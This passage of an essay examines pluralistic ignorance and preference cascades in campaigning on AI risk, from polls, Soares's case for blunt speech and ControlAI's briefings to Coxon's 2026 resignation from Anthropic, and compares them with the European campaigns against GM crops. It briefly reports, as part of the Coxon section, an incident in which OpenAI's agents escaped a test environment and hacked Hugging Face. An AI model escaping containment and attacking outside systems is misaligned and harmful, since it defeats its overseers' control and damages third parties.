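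Two objections weaken the evidence from these gaps. First, people tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones on any subject, because they guess near the middle when they are unsure. This could explain much of the gap when people guess 65% and the truth is 85%, but it can't easily explain why Americans guess that a clear majority is less than half. Second, on the question about income, saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. If some of the 69% would not really pay, the respondents who doubted their neighbours were partly right.

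Geiger and colleagues avoided the second problem in their own study, which asked about beliefs instead of generosity. In the autumn of 2022, they asked 3,653 adults in 11 countries to estimate how many people in their country thought humans were mainly or partly responsible for climate change. They then compared the estimates with national YouGov polls from 2020. The average guess was too low in every country. The error was smallest in Indonesia, at 7.5 percentage points, and largest in Brazil, where 88% held the view and the average guess was 67%.

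### When correcting the mistake changes behaviour

Geiger and colleagues then told a randomly chosen half of the participants the true figure for their country. Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, willingness to voice that opinion to strangers rose by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. There was no change in their willingness to live differently, their support for government action or their belief that their compatriots could solve the problem together. A follow-up with 219 Brazilians suggests that people did take in the figure, since those who saw it raised their estimate of the consensus by about 11 points compared with those who didn't. But the main study gives little reason to expect people to speak up or act once they learn that more people agree with them.

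An experiment in Saudi Arabia had a very different result. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% agreed, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session did. The researchers told a random half the true figure, then offered every man the chance to sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% signed up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives held such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

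Correcting beliefs probably had more effect in Riyadh because the obstacle was fear of other men's disapproval. A husband who wanted his wife to work could act as soon as he learned that his neighbours agreed with him. Someone deciding whether to fly less has other drawbacks to consider, which remain even after they learn that others agree.

Publishing polls is more likely to help AI campaigners with people who already want to act but are holding back for fear of what others think. An official who wants to support a strict bill but thinks his voters would find it eccentric might well support it if a poll showed that they agreed with him. But a voter who ranks AI below prices and health care won't move it up the list on learning that 64% of Americans share her view of its pace.

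### Sharing information or making speech safer

Gavrilets and colleagues combined falsification, silence and mistaken beliefs in one mathematical model. Each person chooses an action x, which is +1 for supporting a new norm in public, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for silence. The person has a private attitude y between −1 and +1, and a belief ỹ about the average attitude of everyone else. The value of an action is

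u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is the benefit of supporting the new norm, and c is what people lose by speaking for either side. The weight k₁ is how much people care about acting on their own attitude, and k₂ is how much they care about the attitudes of others. Silence is worth zero, so people speak only if they expect speaking to be worth more.

Suppose a woman favours the new norm (y = 0.6) but wrongly thinks that most people don't (ỹ = −0.4). If b is 0, the burden of speaking (c) is 0.2 and both weights are 0.5, speaking her mind is worth −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, so she keeps quiet. She would speak if a poll persuaded her that others lean slightly her way (ỹ = 0.2), because speaking would then be worth +0.2. She would also speak if ỹ stayed at −0.4 but a new law reduced c to 0.05, which would make speaking worth +0.05.

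In simulations with 10,000 people, each person's attitudes shifted after every round towards their own actions and the behaviour they saw around them. Their beliefs about others also shifted, but more slowly, and this lag produced pluralistic ignorance even when everyone spoke honestly. Someone who has just changed her mind has no reason to think others have too, and there is little to notice until enough people change their behaviour.

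The best remedy depends on what Gavrilets and colleagues call cultural tightness, which is how strictly a society enforces its norms. In loose cultures, where people mostly follow their own convictions, attitudes change quickly and beliefs about what others think lag behind, so the researchers recommend explaining the benefits of a change and publicising accurate polls and pledges. In tight cultures, where conformity matters more, they recommend making it safer to speak, through anonymity or legal protection, so that a visible minority can form and others can follow. On this reasoning, a campaign aimed at the public in a loose culture should publish polls, and one aimed at employees under strict discipline should press for whistleblower protection.

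Lowering the cost of speaking, as advised for tight cultures, can backfire because the equation applies that cost, c, equally to both sides. If the same woman has a tight culture's weights, with k₁ at 0.2 and k₂ at 0.7, she stays silent at the original cost, but at a cost of 0.05 her best choice is to support the norm she privately opposes. A lower cost leads people to dissent openly only if their conviction already outweighs the pressure they feel. Legal protection might still start a wave of dissent if there are enough of these people, but a measure that weakens the pressure, as real anonymity does, would reach more people.

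The model is not based on data and would be hard to disprove. The gap between attitudes and beliefs rises and then falls, so a survey could find a large or small gap depending on its timing. The model also doesn't fix the length of a time step. The researchers suggest that 500 steps might mean 50 to 100 days for everyday climate choices and 10 to 40 years for views on abortion. Geiger and colleagues tested for a link between tightness and pluralistic ignorance and found only a weak one. After they controlled for actual willingness to pay, a one-step increase in looseness was associated with about three points more pluralistic ignorance, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

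### The trouble with hidden views and hindsight

To show that a view is widespread but hidden, researchers have to find out what people think but won't say. A post on the economics site Econlib describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. The question asked whether they had ever done so to succeed socially or academically, so even one minor instance, such as nodding politely, would count. Readers of the post raised a more serious objection, that students who adjust their opinions to please professors may also have adjusted their answers to please the interviewers, who had an evident point of view.

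Private statements can be insincere too. Only Sunstein's senator knows whether his vote or his note was false. He may have admired the nominee and voted against her out of fear of his party, or he may have opposed her and written the note to stay on good terms.

Hindsight makes cascades look better understood than they are. Once a government has fallen, people who kept quiet have good reason to say they always hated it, and historians can build a convincing story from their accounts. Nobody collects the same testimony in countries where the government survived. Kuran's 1989 article repeated the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that regimes as inefficient as Albania's tend to last indefinitely while the ruling elite stays united. Albania's communists lost power within about three years. Kuran argued that the decisive facts can't be seen beforehand, so his theory is consistent with that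 collapse and with almost any other collapse or survival.

Researchers can still test the parts of the theory separately. They can compare what people say anonymously with what they say in front of others, and they can ask people to guess what others think. Most polls on AI are confidential and ask only for the respondent's own opinion. They show that concern is widespread and that people will admit it to a pollster, but not whether those people know how many others share it. A poll could measure this by asking respondents to guess the result.

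## Private worry about AI among lawmakers, researchers and executives

Campaigners often claim that the people with the most power over AI are more afraid of it than they admit. If that is true, a campaign only has to give a few hundred legislators, senior researchers and executives a reason to say publicly what they already think, which is easier than changing their minds. But a campaign that relies on the claim will count on support it doesn't have if the claim is false. National polls can't test it, because a sample of 2,000 adults includes few, if any, people from these groups. The evidence comes from private dinners, a series of briefings in Britain and one public resignation.

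### Soares's case for blunt speech

Nate Soares made the claim in 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that he leads. He was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence he wrote with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official, however, worried that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

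Soares thinks such guests do harm by being timid. Listeners judge an unfamiliar claim partly by how the speaker seems to feel about it. An advocate who mentions extinction apologetically, or substitutes a smaller danger, signals that the fear is shameful, and listeners treat it that way. If he is right, advocates help to create the pluralistic ignorance they complain about. He also thinks politicians notice when a message is inconsistent. Someone who believes everyone may die but asks only for annual reports from AI companies seems to be hiding their real purpose.

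Soares uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out what one believes. He isn't recommending a harsher tone, and he accepts that arrogance can provoke a backlash. He points out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and highly cited researchers have voiced the same fear, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe idea.

His main evidence is how people responded to requests to endorse the book, which has a very blunt title. He recalls that he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with prominent people they were remotely connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

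### What private praise is worth

Soares admits that his evidence is selective. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they asked, but it soon became disorganized, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Most of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction never answered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

The endorsements also support only part of his argument. Five of seven national security professionals praised an alarming book under their own names, which suggests that blunt messages can succeed, but these people were evidently not hiding their opinion. The legislators and AI staff who declined might be hiding theirs for fear of the reaction, but they may instead have disagreed with the book, lacked the time to read it or had a rule against endorsements.

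Private praise is weak evidence because officials risk nothing by giving it. Some of Soares's acquaintances suspect that officials just tell him what they think their supporters want to hear, and a politician at dinner with people who worry about AI has an obvious reason to sound worried. A member of Congress can also sincerely call a book important without accepting that everyone will die, and declining to endorse it would then accurately reflect a mixed opinion.

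The dinner also doesn't show that the guests' embarrassment had kept anyone quiet, since one official was ready to discuss extinction and spoke up despite it. Some people who share Soares's concern accept his advice about embarrassment but not the message he attaches to it. They think advocates should state, without apology, whatever position they can defend with conviction, which may be only that the danger is real and society is doing too little about it.

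### Honest doubt and bolder bills

Some of the caution that Soares calls cowardice is real uncertainty. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She finds that risk intolerable, but she also expects AI to turn out acceptably in most possible futures. A badly designed halt could make many of those futures worse, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead. She can't honestly tell a senator that AI development should stop without explaining who would stop it and how. Critics of Soares compare her position with that of the Iranian leftists who had good reason to demand an end to the Shah's rule, though much depended on how it ended.

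Such a researcher can still mislead the senator without lying, by leaving out the most important part of her opinion. If she would prefer a well-run international halt to the present race but says only that stopping is naive, the senator will conclude that an expert is content for the race to continue. She could avoid this by saying both that she wishes companies weren't racing and that she distrusts most of the plans for making them stop.

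Soares and a friend disagree about whether SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that passed and was then vetoed, was too timid. While the friend was helping to draft it, Soares advised making the bill explicit about extinction and giving it real force. The friend took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares noted that Senator Ted Cruz attacked AI regulation for putting the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance said it would entrench existing companies. Neither was responding to an argument about extinction, which suggested to Soares that politicians had never heard one in the bill. He concedes that he and his friend each saw the same events as support for what they already believed.

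The friend has the better case on the narrow question of passing a law. The companies and investors who lobbied against a mild bill would have fought a severe one harder, and it is hard to name an opponent of SB 1047 who would have supported a stricter bill. Soares has since said he remembers expecting a bolder bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allows that hindsight may have shaped the memory. His advice is therefore a bet that an honest defeat now makes a stronger law possible later, which may be too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within three years.

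The friend later admitted that the book's endorsements were hard to reconcile with their view of what Washington would accept, but added that the success of blunt speech in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. AI systems had become far more capable in between. If officials grew more receptive because they could see what the systems did, bold and timid advocates alike would have found 2025 easier.

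### Uninformed or silent

Lawmakers may also say little about AI because they know little about it. The best evidence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that asks politicians to regulate the most powerful systems. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of these had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to study the subject, since an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them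 busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none.

Many of the lawmakers García Martínez met were not hiding a fear of AI, because they did not know the reasons to be afraid. She would show them a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and some were surprised, even uncomfortable, to find that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it. One parliamentarian assured the team that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would step in. A staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even the recipes were not very good.

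García Martínez is also more careful than Soares about polite approval. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looks at what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. Her most important measure is whether they publicly support ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the concern that AI could cause extinction and calls for targeted regulation. One in three of the lawmakers she met did so, although people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

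That result supports Soares's claim that advocates badly underestimate how much legislators will say in public. But it also undermines him, because the lawmakers' earlier silence seems to have come mostly from not having thought about the matter, which calls for teaching more than courage. The two groups' experiences may differ because they met different people. An American official who accepts a dinner invitation from AI safety advocates has probably already read about superintelligence, while García Martínez approached many legislators with no known interest in the subject.

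The one-in-three figure alone doesn't show whether the lawmakers who signed after a briefing already had a private fear and needed someone to make it respectable, or had no opinion and found the argument convincing. A confidential questionnaire before the briefing would have distinguished the two, and giving a randomly chosen half a milder pitch would have shown whether bluntness helped. ControlAI was campaigning and did neither. It also met only those who agreed to a meeting, so the share of all parliamentarians who would sign is probably lower.

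### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Researchers at AI companies know the technology well, so ignorance would not explain silence among them. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

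In his third post, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately," he added, without naming any of them. In later posts, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026), he said that Anthropic understood the stakes but kept racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

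Current lab employees soon agreed with him in public. The most senior at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution", and two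 of the company's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that staff at Google DeepMind also joined in.

The companies were more guarded. Anthropic gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that developers pace their work. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

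Politicians reacted within about two days. Cruz, who had earlier warned against regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Senator Bernie Sanders also spoke up, but he had announced his bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned.

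A public statement like Cruz's can reveal little about what the speaker thought before making it. On his podcast in early 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity, in a tone that Soares remembers as somewhat dismissive. He may have been hiding his worry then and felt free to voice it by September 2026, but he may instead have changed his mind or wanted to be on the right side of a popular story.

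### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg, in Fortune, counts at least four notable warnings from inside the industry before Coxon's, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 and the letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July 2026. Most came from people with far more standing than Coxon, who was 27 and had only recently joined Anthropic.

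Lichtenberg finds two concrete differences in 2026. Senior colleagues publicly backed the warning, and politicians of both parties responded at once. The politicians' response can't explain much of the post's popularity, because it was partly a result of that popularity. The colleagues' support is a better explanation. In paddo's view, one man's resignation is only a claim, but it becomes a disclosure when the company's head of alignment science endorses it and attaches a number. Hubinger's reply alone drew 41 million views.

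Another explanation is that the audience had changed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also in Fortune, points to growing worry about jobs and data centres, and to the Hugging Face attack, a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the public was less receptive to earlier warnings, and that this had changed by September as AI became visibly more powerful. Garfinkle (2026) makes the same point in Fortune's newsletter, in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, under a heading saying that people were finally scared enough to believe an old message.

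These explanations are compatible, since a trigger event such as the Hugging Face attack can make people more receptive to a credible insider. But with only one case on this scale, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Luck may also have mattered, which would be consistent with the threshold model.

### The charge of organised publicity

Sceptics soon suggested that the outcry was staged. They found that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo regards the timing of the interview as the result of an ordinary press embargo. Sceptics also alleged that AI safety organisations had funded the episode. paddo found those claims less well supported, and nobody had answered them.

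Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks complete human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, had no reason to defend Coxon's message, but he concluded that Coxon was sincere. He called the launch "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups that morning to amplify his posts, and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the posts to spread so far.

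Good preparation can explain the first hour of publicity, but not the five days that followed. Hinton also gave a newspaper interview when he left Google, and his departure set off nothing comparable. If Hubinger and the other colleagues had agreed before Coxon posted that they would speak, their statements would be weak evidence about hidden fear, because they would show little about how one person's candour affects another's. Neither paddo nor Lambert reports any sign of such an agreement.

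Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction sells AI by making it sound immensely powerful. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, so he had none to promote. Serazio's argument has more force against executives, who do own shares. Coxon says that executives play down their fear in public, while Serazio's argument implies that they have reason to play it up. Both could be true of the same executive, who might stress AI's power to investors and use milder language with a regulator.

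### Whether it was a preference cascade

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, called the episode a preference cascade, and paddo adopted the term. In a preference cascade, open statements spread rapidly because each makes the next easier to make. The September statements seem to fit this pattern. A junior researcher spoke first, a senior colleague agreed, others followed from rival companies, and within a week a chief executive had joined them.

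In a true cascade, the people who followed would have been hiding their opinion before, but the best-known of them had not. Hubinger had issued similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us "just murders us". Pachocki had published an essay on the dangers of self-improving AI, *An Alien Mind*, just before Coxon resigned, and had signed the July letter, as had some of Anthropic's co-founders. Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Coxon's resignation gave these people a far larger audience.

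It remains plausible that executives admitted the fear but concealed its strength. Signing a sentence about "the risk of extinction" alongside hundreds of others reveals much less than saying that extinction is more than 10% likely within a decade and that one's employer has no plan to prevent it. Coxon accuses people of such concealment in his third post, which describes them softening their words for the press. But he offered no names, messages or dates, and Forlini criticised the thread for providing no proof. Coxon's colleagues confirmed that they themselves believe AI could kill everyone, but not that particular executives say one thing in private and another in public. Amodei did not admit to doing so in his remark to CNN either.

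The less famous employees might provide better evidence of a cascade. If a safety researcher at OpenAI who had never criticised the labs' pace did so on 9 September because Hubinger had, that would be a real case. Showing it would require a record of what each person had said before, and ideally the same anonymous survey of lab staff before and after the resignation. Lambert believes a substantial group of employees at the leading developers share Coxon's view, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

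He also thinks that working inside these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgement, and he describes their staff as working with "a religious energy". If so, social pressure inside a lab may push people towards expressing fear, a possibility that Coxon's supporters seldom consider. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Newton observes that a sense of doom helps the company attract staff. An employee there who privately thinks the idea of extinction is absurd may have as much reason to keep quiet as a frightened employee would at an ordinary software firm.

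There was much less agreement that the work should stop, which is the riskier opinion to voice at such a company. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models, and two OpenAI staff said that the labs should slow down. Hubinger endorsed the fear but defended his employer's efforts, and Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo puts it, Amodei shared the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite. A campaign for a halt needs people inside the labs who secretly favour one, but of the many insiders who said in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone, nearly all went back to working on it.

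## How European campaigns stopped genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, campaigners drove genetically modified (GM) food out of most European supermarkets, even though they had almost no allies inside the companies that developed it. The European Union approved no new GM food for about six years. Scientists make a GM crop by altering its DNA directly, for instance so that it survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. Like frontier AI, GM crops came from a few rich companies that expected to transform the world economy.

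### Approval and acceptance before 1996

Researchers first spliced new genes into bacteria in 1973 and produced the first GM plant, a tobacco, in 1982. Farmers adopted GM crops quickly once companies began selling them widely. The area planted worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us*, a history for the Sentience Institute (Mohorčich, 2018).

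Europe seemed likely to follow. The EU had approved 18 GM plant varieties by October 1998, according to a chronology by the campaign site GMWatch, *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). British shops had sold cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast since the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains added GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Consumers received both products fairly well, according to Durant and Lindsey's study for the British Parliament's science office, *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’* (2000). The tomato paste, labelled "genetically altered", outsold its competitors in the summer of 1996.

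Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, cites surveys from before the food scares in which a sizeable majority of Europeans considered genetically modified products harmful, and 85% of that majority wanted stricter rules. In 1995 the European Parliament voted by 240 to 188 against a law on biotechnology patents, though it passed a softer version two years later. A 1990 EU law required separate approval for anything made by genetic engineering, however harmless the result, whereas the United States mostly judged the finished product. The EU law attracted little public interest at the time, but opponents could later obstruct the approval procedure it created.

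### Mad cow disease, mixed soya and the press

In March 1996 the British health minister announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had appeared in people. Its most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the announcement discredited the officials who vouched for the safety of food. That autumn, American shipments of soya and maize to Europe began to include GM crops mixed with ordinary ones. Because these crops went unlabelled into many processed foods, shoppers could not avoid them as they could the tomato paste.

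Opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 in every country that the EU's Eurobarometer survey covered in both years, according to the figures Mohorčich reproduces. The first five countries below are the ones whose governments later blocked new approvals.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed to GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
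| Denmark | 57% | 65% |
| Italy | 39% | 51% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |

In Britain, opposition rose from a third to just over half. BSE, the soya shipments, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and a growing campaign all came between the two surveys, so the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

British press coverage of GM food increased sharply in February 1999. The previous August a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, had said on television that GM potatoes damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the work, and his institute suspended him. On 12 February The Guardian printed a letter from about 20 scientists who supported him, and for the next 8 to 10 days GM food was the lead story across the national media. The Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday had already begun campaigning for a moratorium. When the prime minister, Tony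 Blair, said he was happy to eat GM food, the Mirror called him "The Prime Monster". Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside his front door.

Durant and Lindsey found that political correspondents wrote between 32% and 45% of the news articles at each stage, while science and technology correspondents never wrote more than 15%. In January, a quarter of the articles on GM food also mentioned BSE or a related term. Editors treated GM food as a question of whom to trust, so scientists who answered with evidence about potatoes addressed only a small part of the story.

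### Why the supermarkets gave way

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in April 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-label products. By the end of 1999 every British supermarket chain had promised to do the same, according to Levidow and Bijman's *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* (2002). Unilever stopped using GM ingredients in its European production, and Nestlé, Europe's largest food manufacturer, promised to exclude them as far as it could where the public demanded it. Nobody had forced the companies to give up the GM soya and maize, which had passed the EU's safety checks.

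Supermarkets could give in to the campaigns at little cost, because non-GM soya and maize were still on the market and shoppers couldn't taste the difference. Retailers had to find separate supplies and keep records to prove where the grain came from, but most charged customers nothing extra. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour, Migros, Delhaize and others shared this work through a buying consortium, which also kept them from competing over whose food had fewer GM ingredients.

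Supermarkets risked more by refusing to drop genetically modified ingredients than by agreeing. Five chains sold about 70% of Britain's groceries by 1995, so each had a great deal of trade to lose to its rivals. They competed on quality and sold many products under their own names, so a scare about an ingredient also damaged trust in the shop. Mohorčich quotes Rachel Schurman and William Munro, who wrote that supermarkets held a position "that was both very powerful and very vulnerable".

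Supermarkets used that power to pass the campaign's demand up the supply chain. They told manufacturers what they would accept, manufacturers told grain traders, and farmers stopped buying seed for crops they might not be able to sell. Friends of the Earth and its allies therefore needed to frighten only a few dozen companies, none of which had invested in the technology. Even a mild request could be enough. When the two largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers in mid-1999 to label GM ingredients, most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid the label. French chains that owned supermarkets in Spain extended their policy there, although opposition was low.

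*Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) argues that a primary reason for the European movement's success was the structure of the industry it attacked, meaning the industry's economics, organisation and culture. The seed companies depended on food companies, which did not depend on them. Sociologists who study protest had mostly asked what makes governments give way, and the paper argues that industry structure deserves as much attention.

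Syngenta, a Swiss seed company, provided a good test of her argument in May 2004. The European Commission had just approved its GM sweetcorn for human consumption, so Syngenta could legally sell it, but the company decided not to. The director general, André Goig, said that the food industry had refused to stock GM corn and that the approval therefore had "no financial impact", according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004).

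The campaign achieved less against GM animal feed, which shoppers could not see. Most soya and maize is fed to animals, in quantities that make it much harder to keep GM and non-GM crops separate, and meat from those animals needed no GM label. Some retailers promised meat from animals raised on non-GM feed, but by 2002 such feed was well established mainly in Britain and France.

Other activists attacked the research directly by destroying experimental crops. They did much of this in secret, because they cared more about making trials expensive than about publicity. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though sabotage was not the only cause, since companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would buy. Protest also affected decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German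 pharmaceutical firms, found that protest weakened the executives who championed biotechnology and made investment look less certain, and that some firms moved money away from projects in Germany.

### Five governments and an unofficial moratorium

The EU's approval procedure let any member government object to a product or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg did so readily, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth put officials from these countries in touch with sympathetic scientists and research. The companies had expected no trouble, and one activist recalled that their applications were "really quite sketchy", which made them easy to criticise. Approvals stopped in 1998, after the last new GM food was approved in April and the last live plants, two carnations, in October. Several governments had meanwhile banned products that the EU had already approved.

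In June 1999 France asked the EU's environment ministers for a formal moratorium. The Independent reported that they rejected the idea after Britain objected that it would be illegal. A minister told Parliament that the Council's lawyers agreed with Britain (Hansard, 1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then announced that they would use their powers to prevent any new authorisation until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, six more governments signed a similar statement calling for stricter rules. Five of the 15 member states were enough to block approvals, so they could impose a moratorium in practice without a formal agreement.

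Approvals therefore stopped before most supermarkets acted, so the retail campaign can't have caused the halt, though it may have helped to prolong it. France supported biotechnology in 1997, but its government changed sides under pressure from protests at home. The moratorium kept out new products, but the 18 varieties approved earlier were still legal in most of the EU, and supermarkets kept those out of food.

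### Why the American campaign achieved less

In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compare the British movement with an American one they regard as similar. The British movement effectively closed the market for GM food, but the American one had "a negligible impact". By 2006 almost 90% of American soya and 60% of American maize was GM.

American campaigners lacked both openings that Europeans had used. Grocery retailing was less concentrated in the United States than in Europe, while grain handling and processing was more concentrated, and the grain firms did not want to run two separate supply chains. The United States also had no equivalent of the five governments. Federal agencies decided on new crops, often after a simple notification, and the states had little say.

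The United States also had events that could have set off mass opposition. In 1999 a study suggested that one GM maize was poisonous to monarch butterfly caterpillars. In 2000 another GM maize, StarLink, turned up in taco shells although it was approved only for animal feed. Neither story held the public's attention for long. When pollsters asked Americans an open question about what food labels should tell them, only 1–2% mentioned GM ingredients.

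"Negligible" is too strong for some crops, however. Restaurant chains and caterers told American farmers that they feared a campaign about GM french fries, and farmers gave up the GM potato. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz stopped using GM ingredients in 1999. These exceptions support Schurman's explanation, because a few companies with famous brands stood between the farmer and the public, as supermarkets did in Europe.

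Stephan thinks that explanations based on industry and institutions leave out the most important thing, which is why Europeans objected. He traces their opposition to moral values and to what food and farming mean to them, and points out that many European focus groups never used the word "risk". He also rejects the theory that Europe was protecting its own companies, since Syngenta and Bayer lost their home market. Culture plausibly explains how strongly Europeans felt, but it changes slowly and can't by itself explain why Greek opposition rose by 30 points in three years. Stephan accepts that BSE and similar events acted as catalysts. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of shoppers' values from the effect of the shops.

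### What lasted

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 and won. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's history of the case, a WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which the EU had denied. The panel also found that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products at issue and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

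Losing the case changed little. A year before the ruling, ministers had voted down all eight of the Commission's proposals to lift national bans, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but the two sides suspended the proceedings a month later. By then the EU had replaced the moratorium with strict rules on labelling and traceability. It has since approved only one more GM crop for cultivation, a potato in 2010, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. European farmers, mainly in Spain, still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved before the moratorium.

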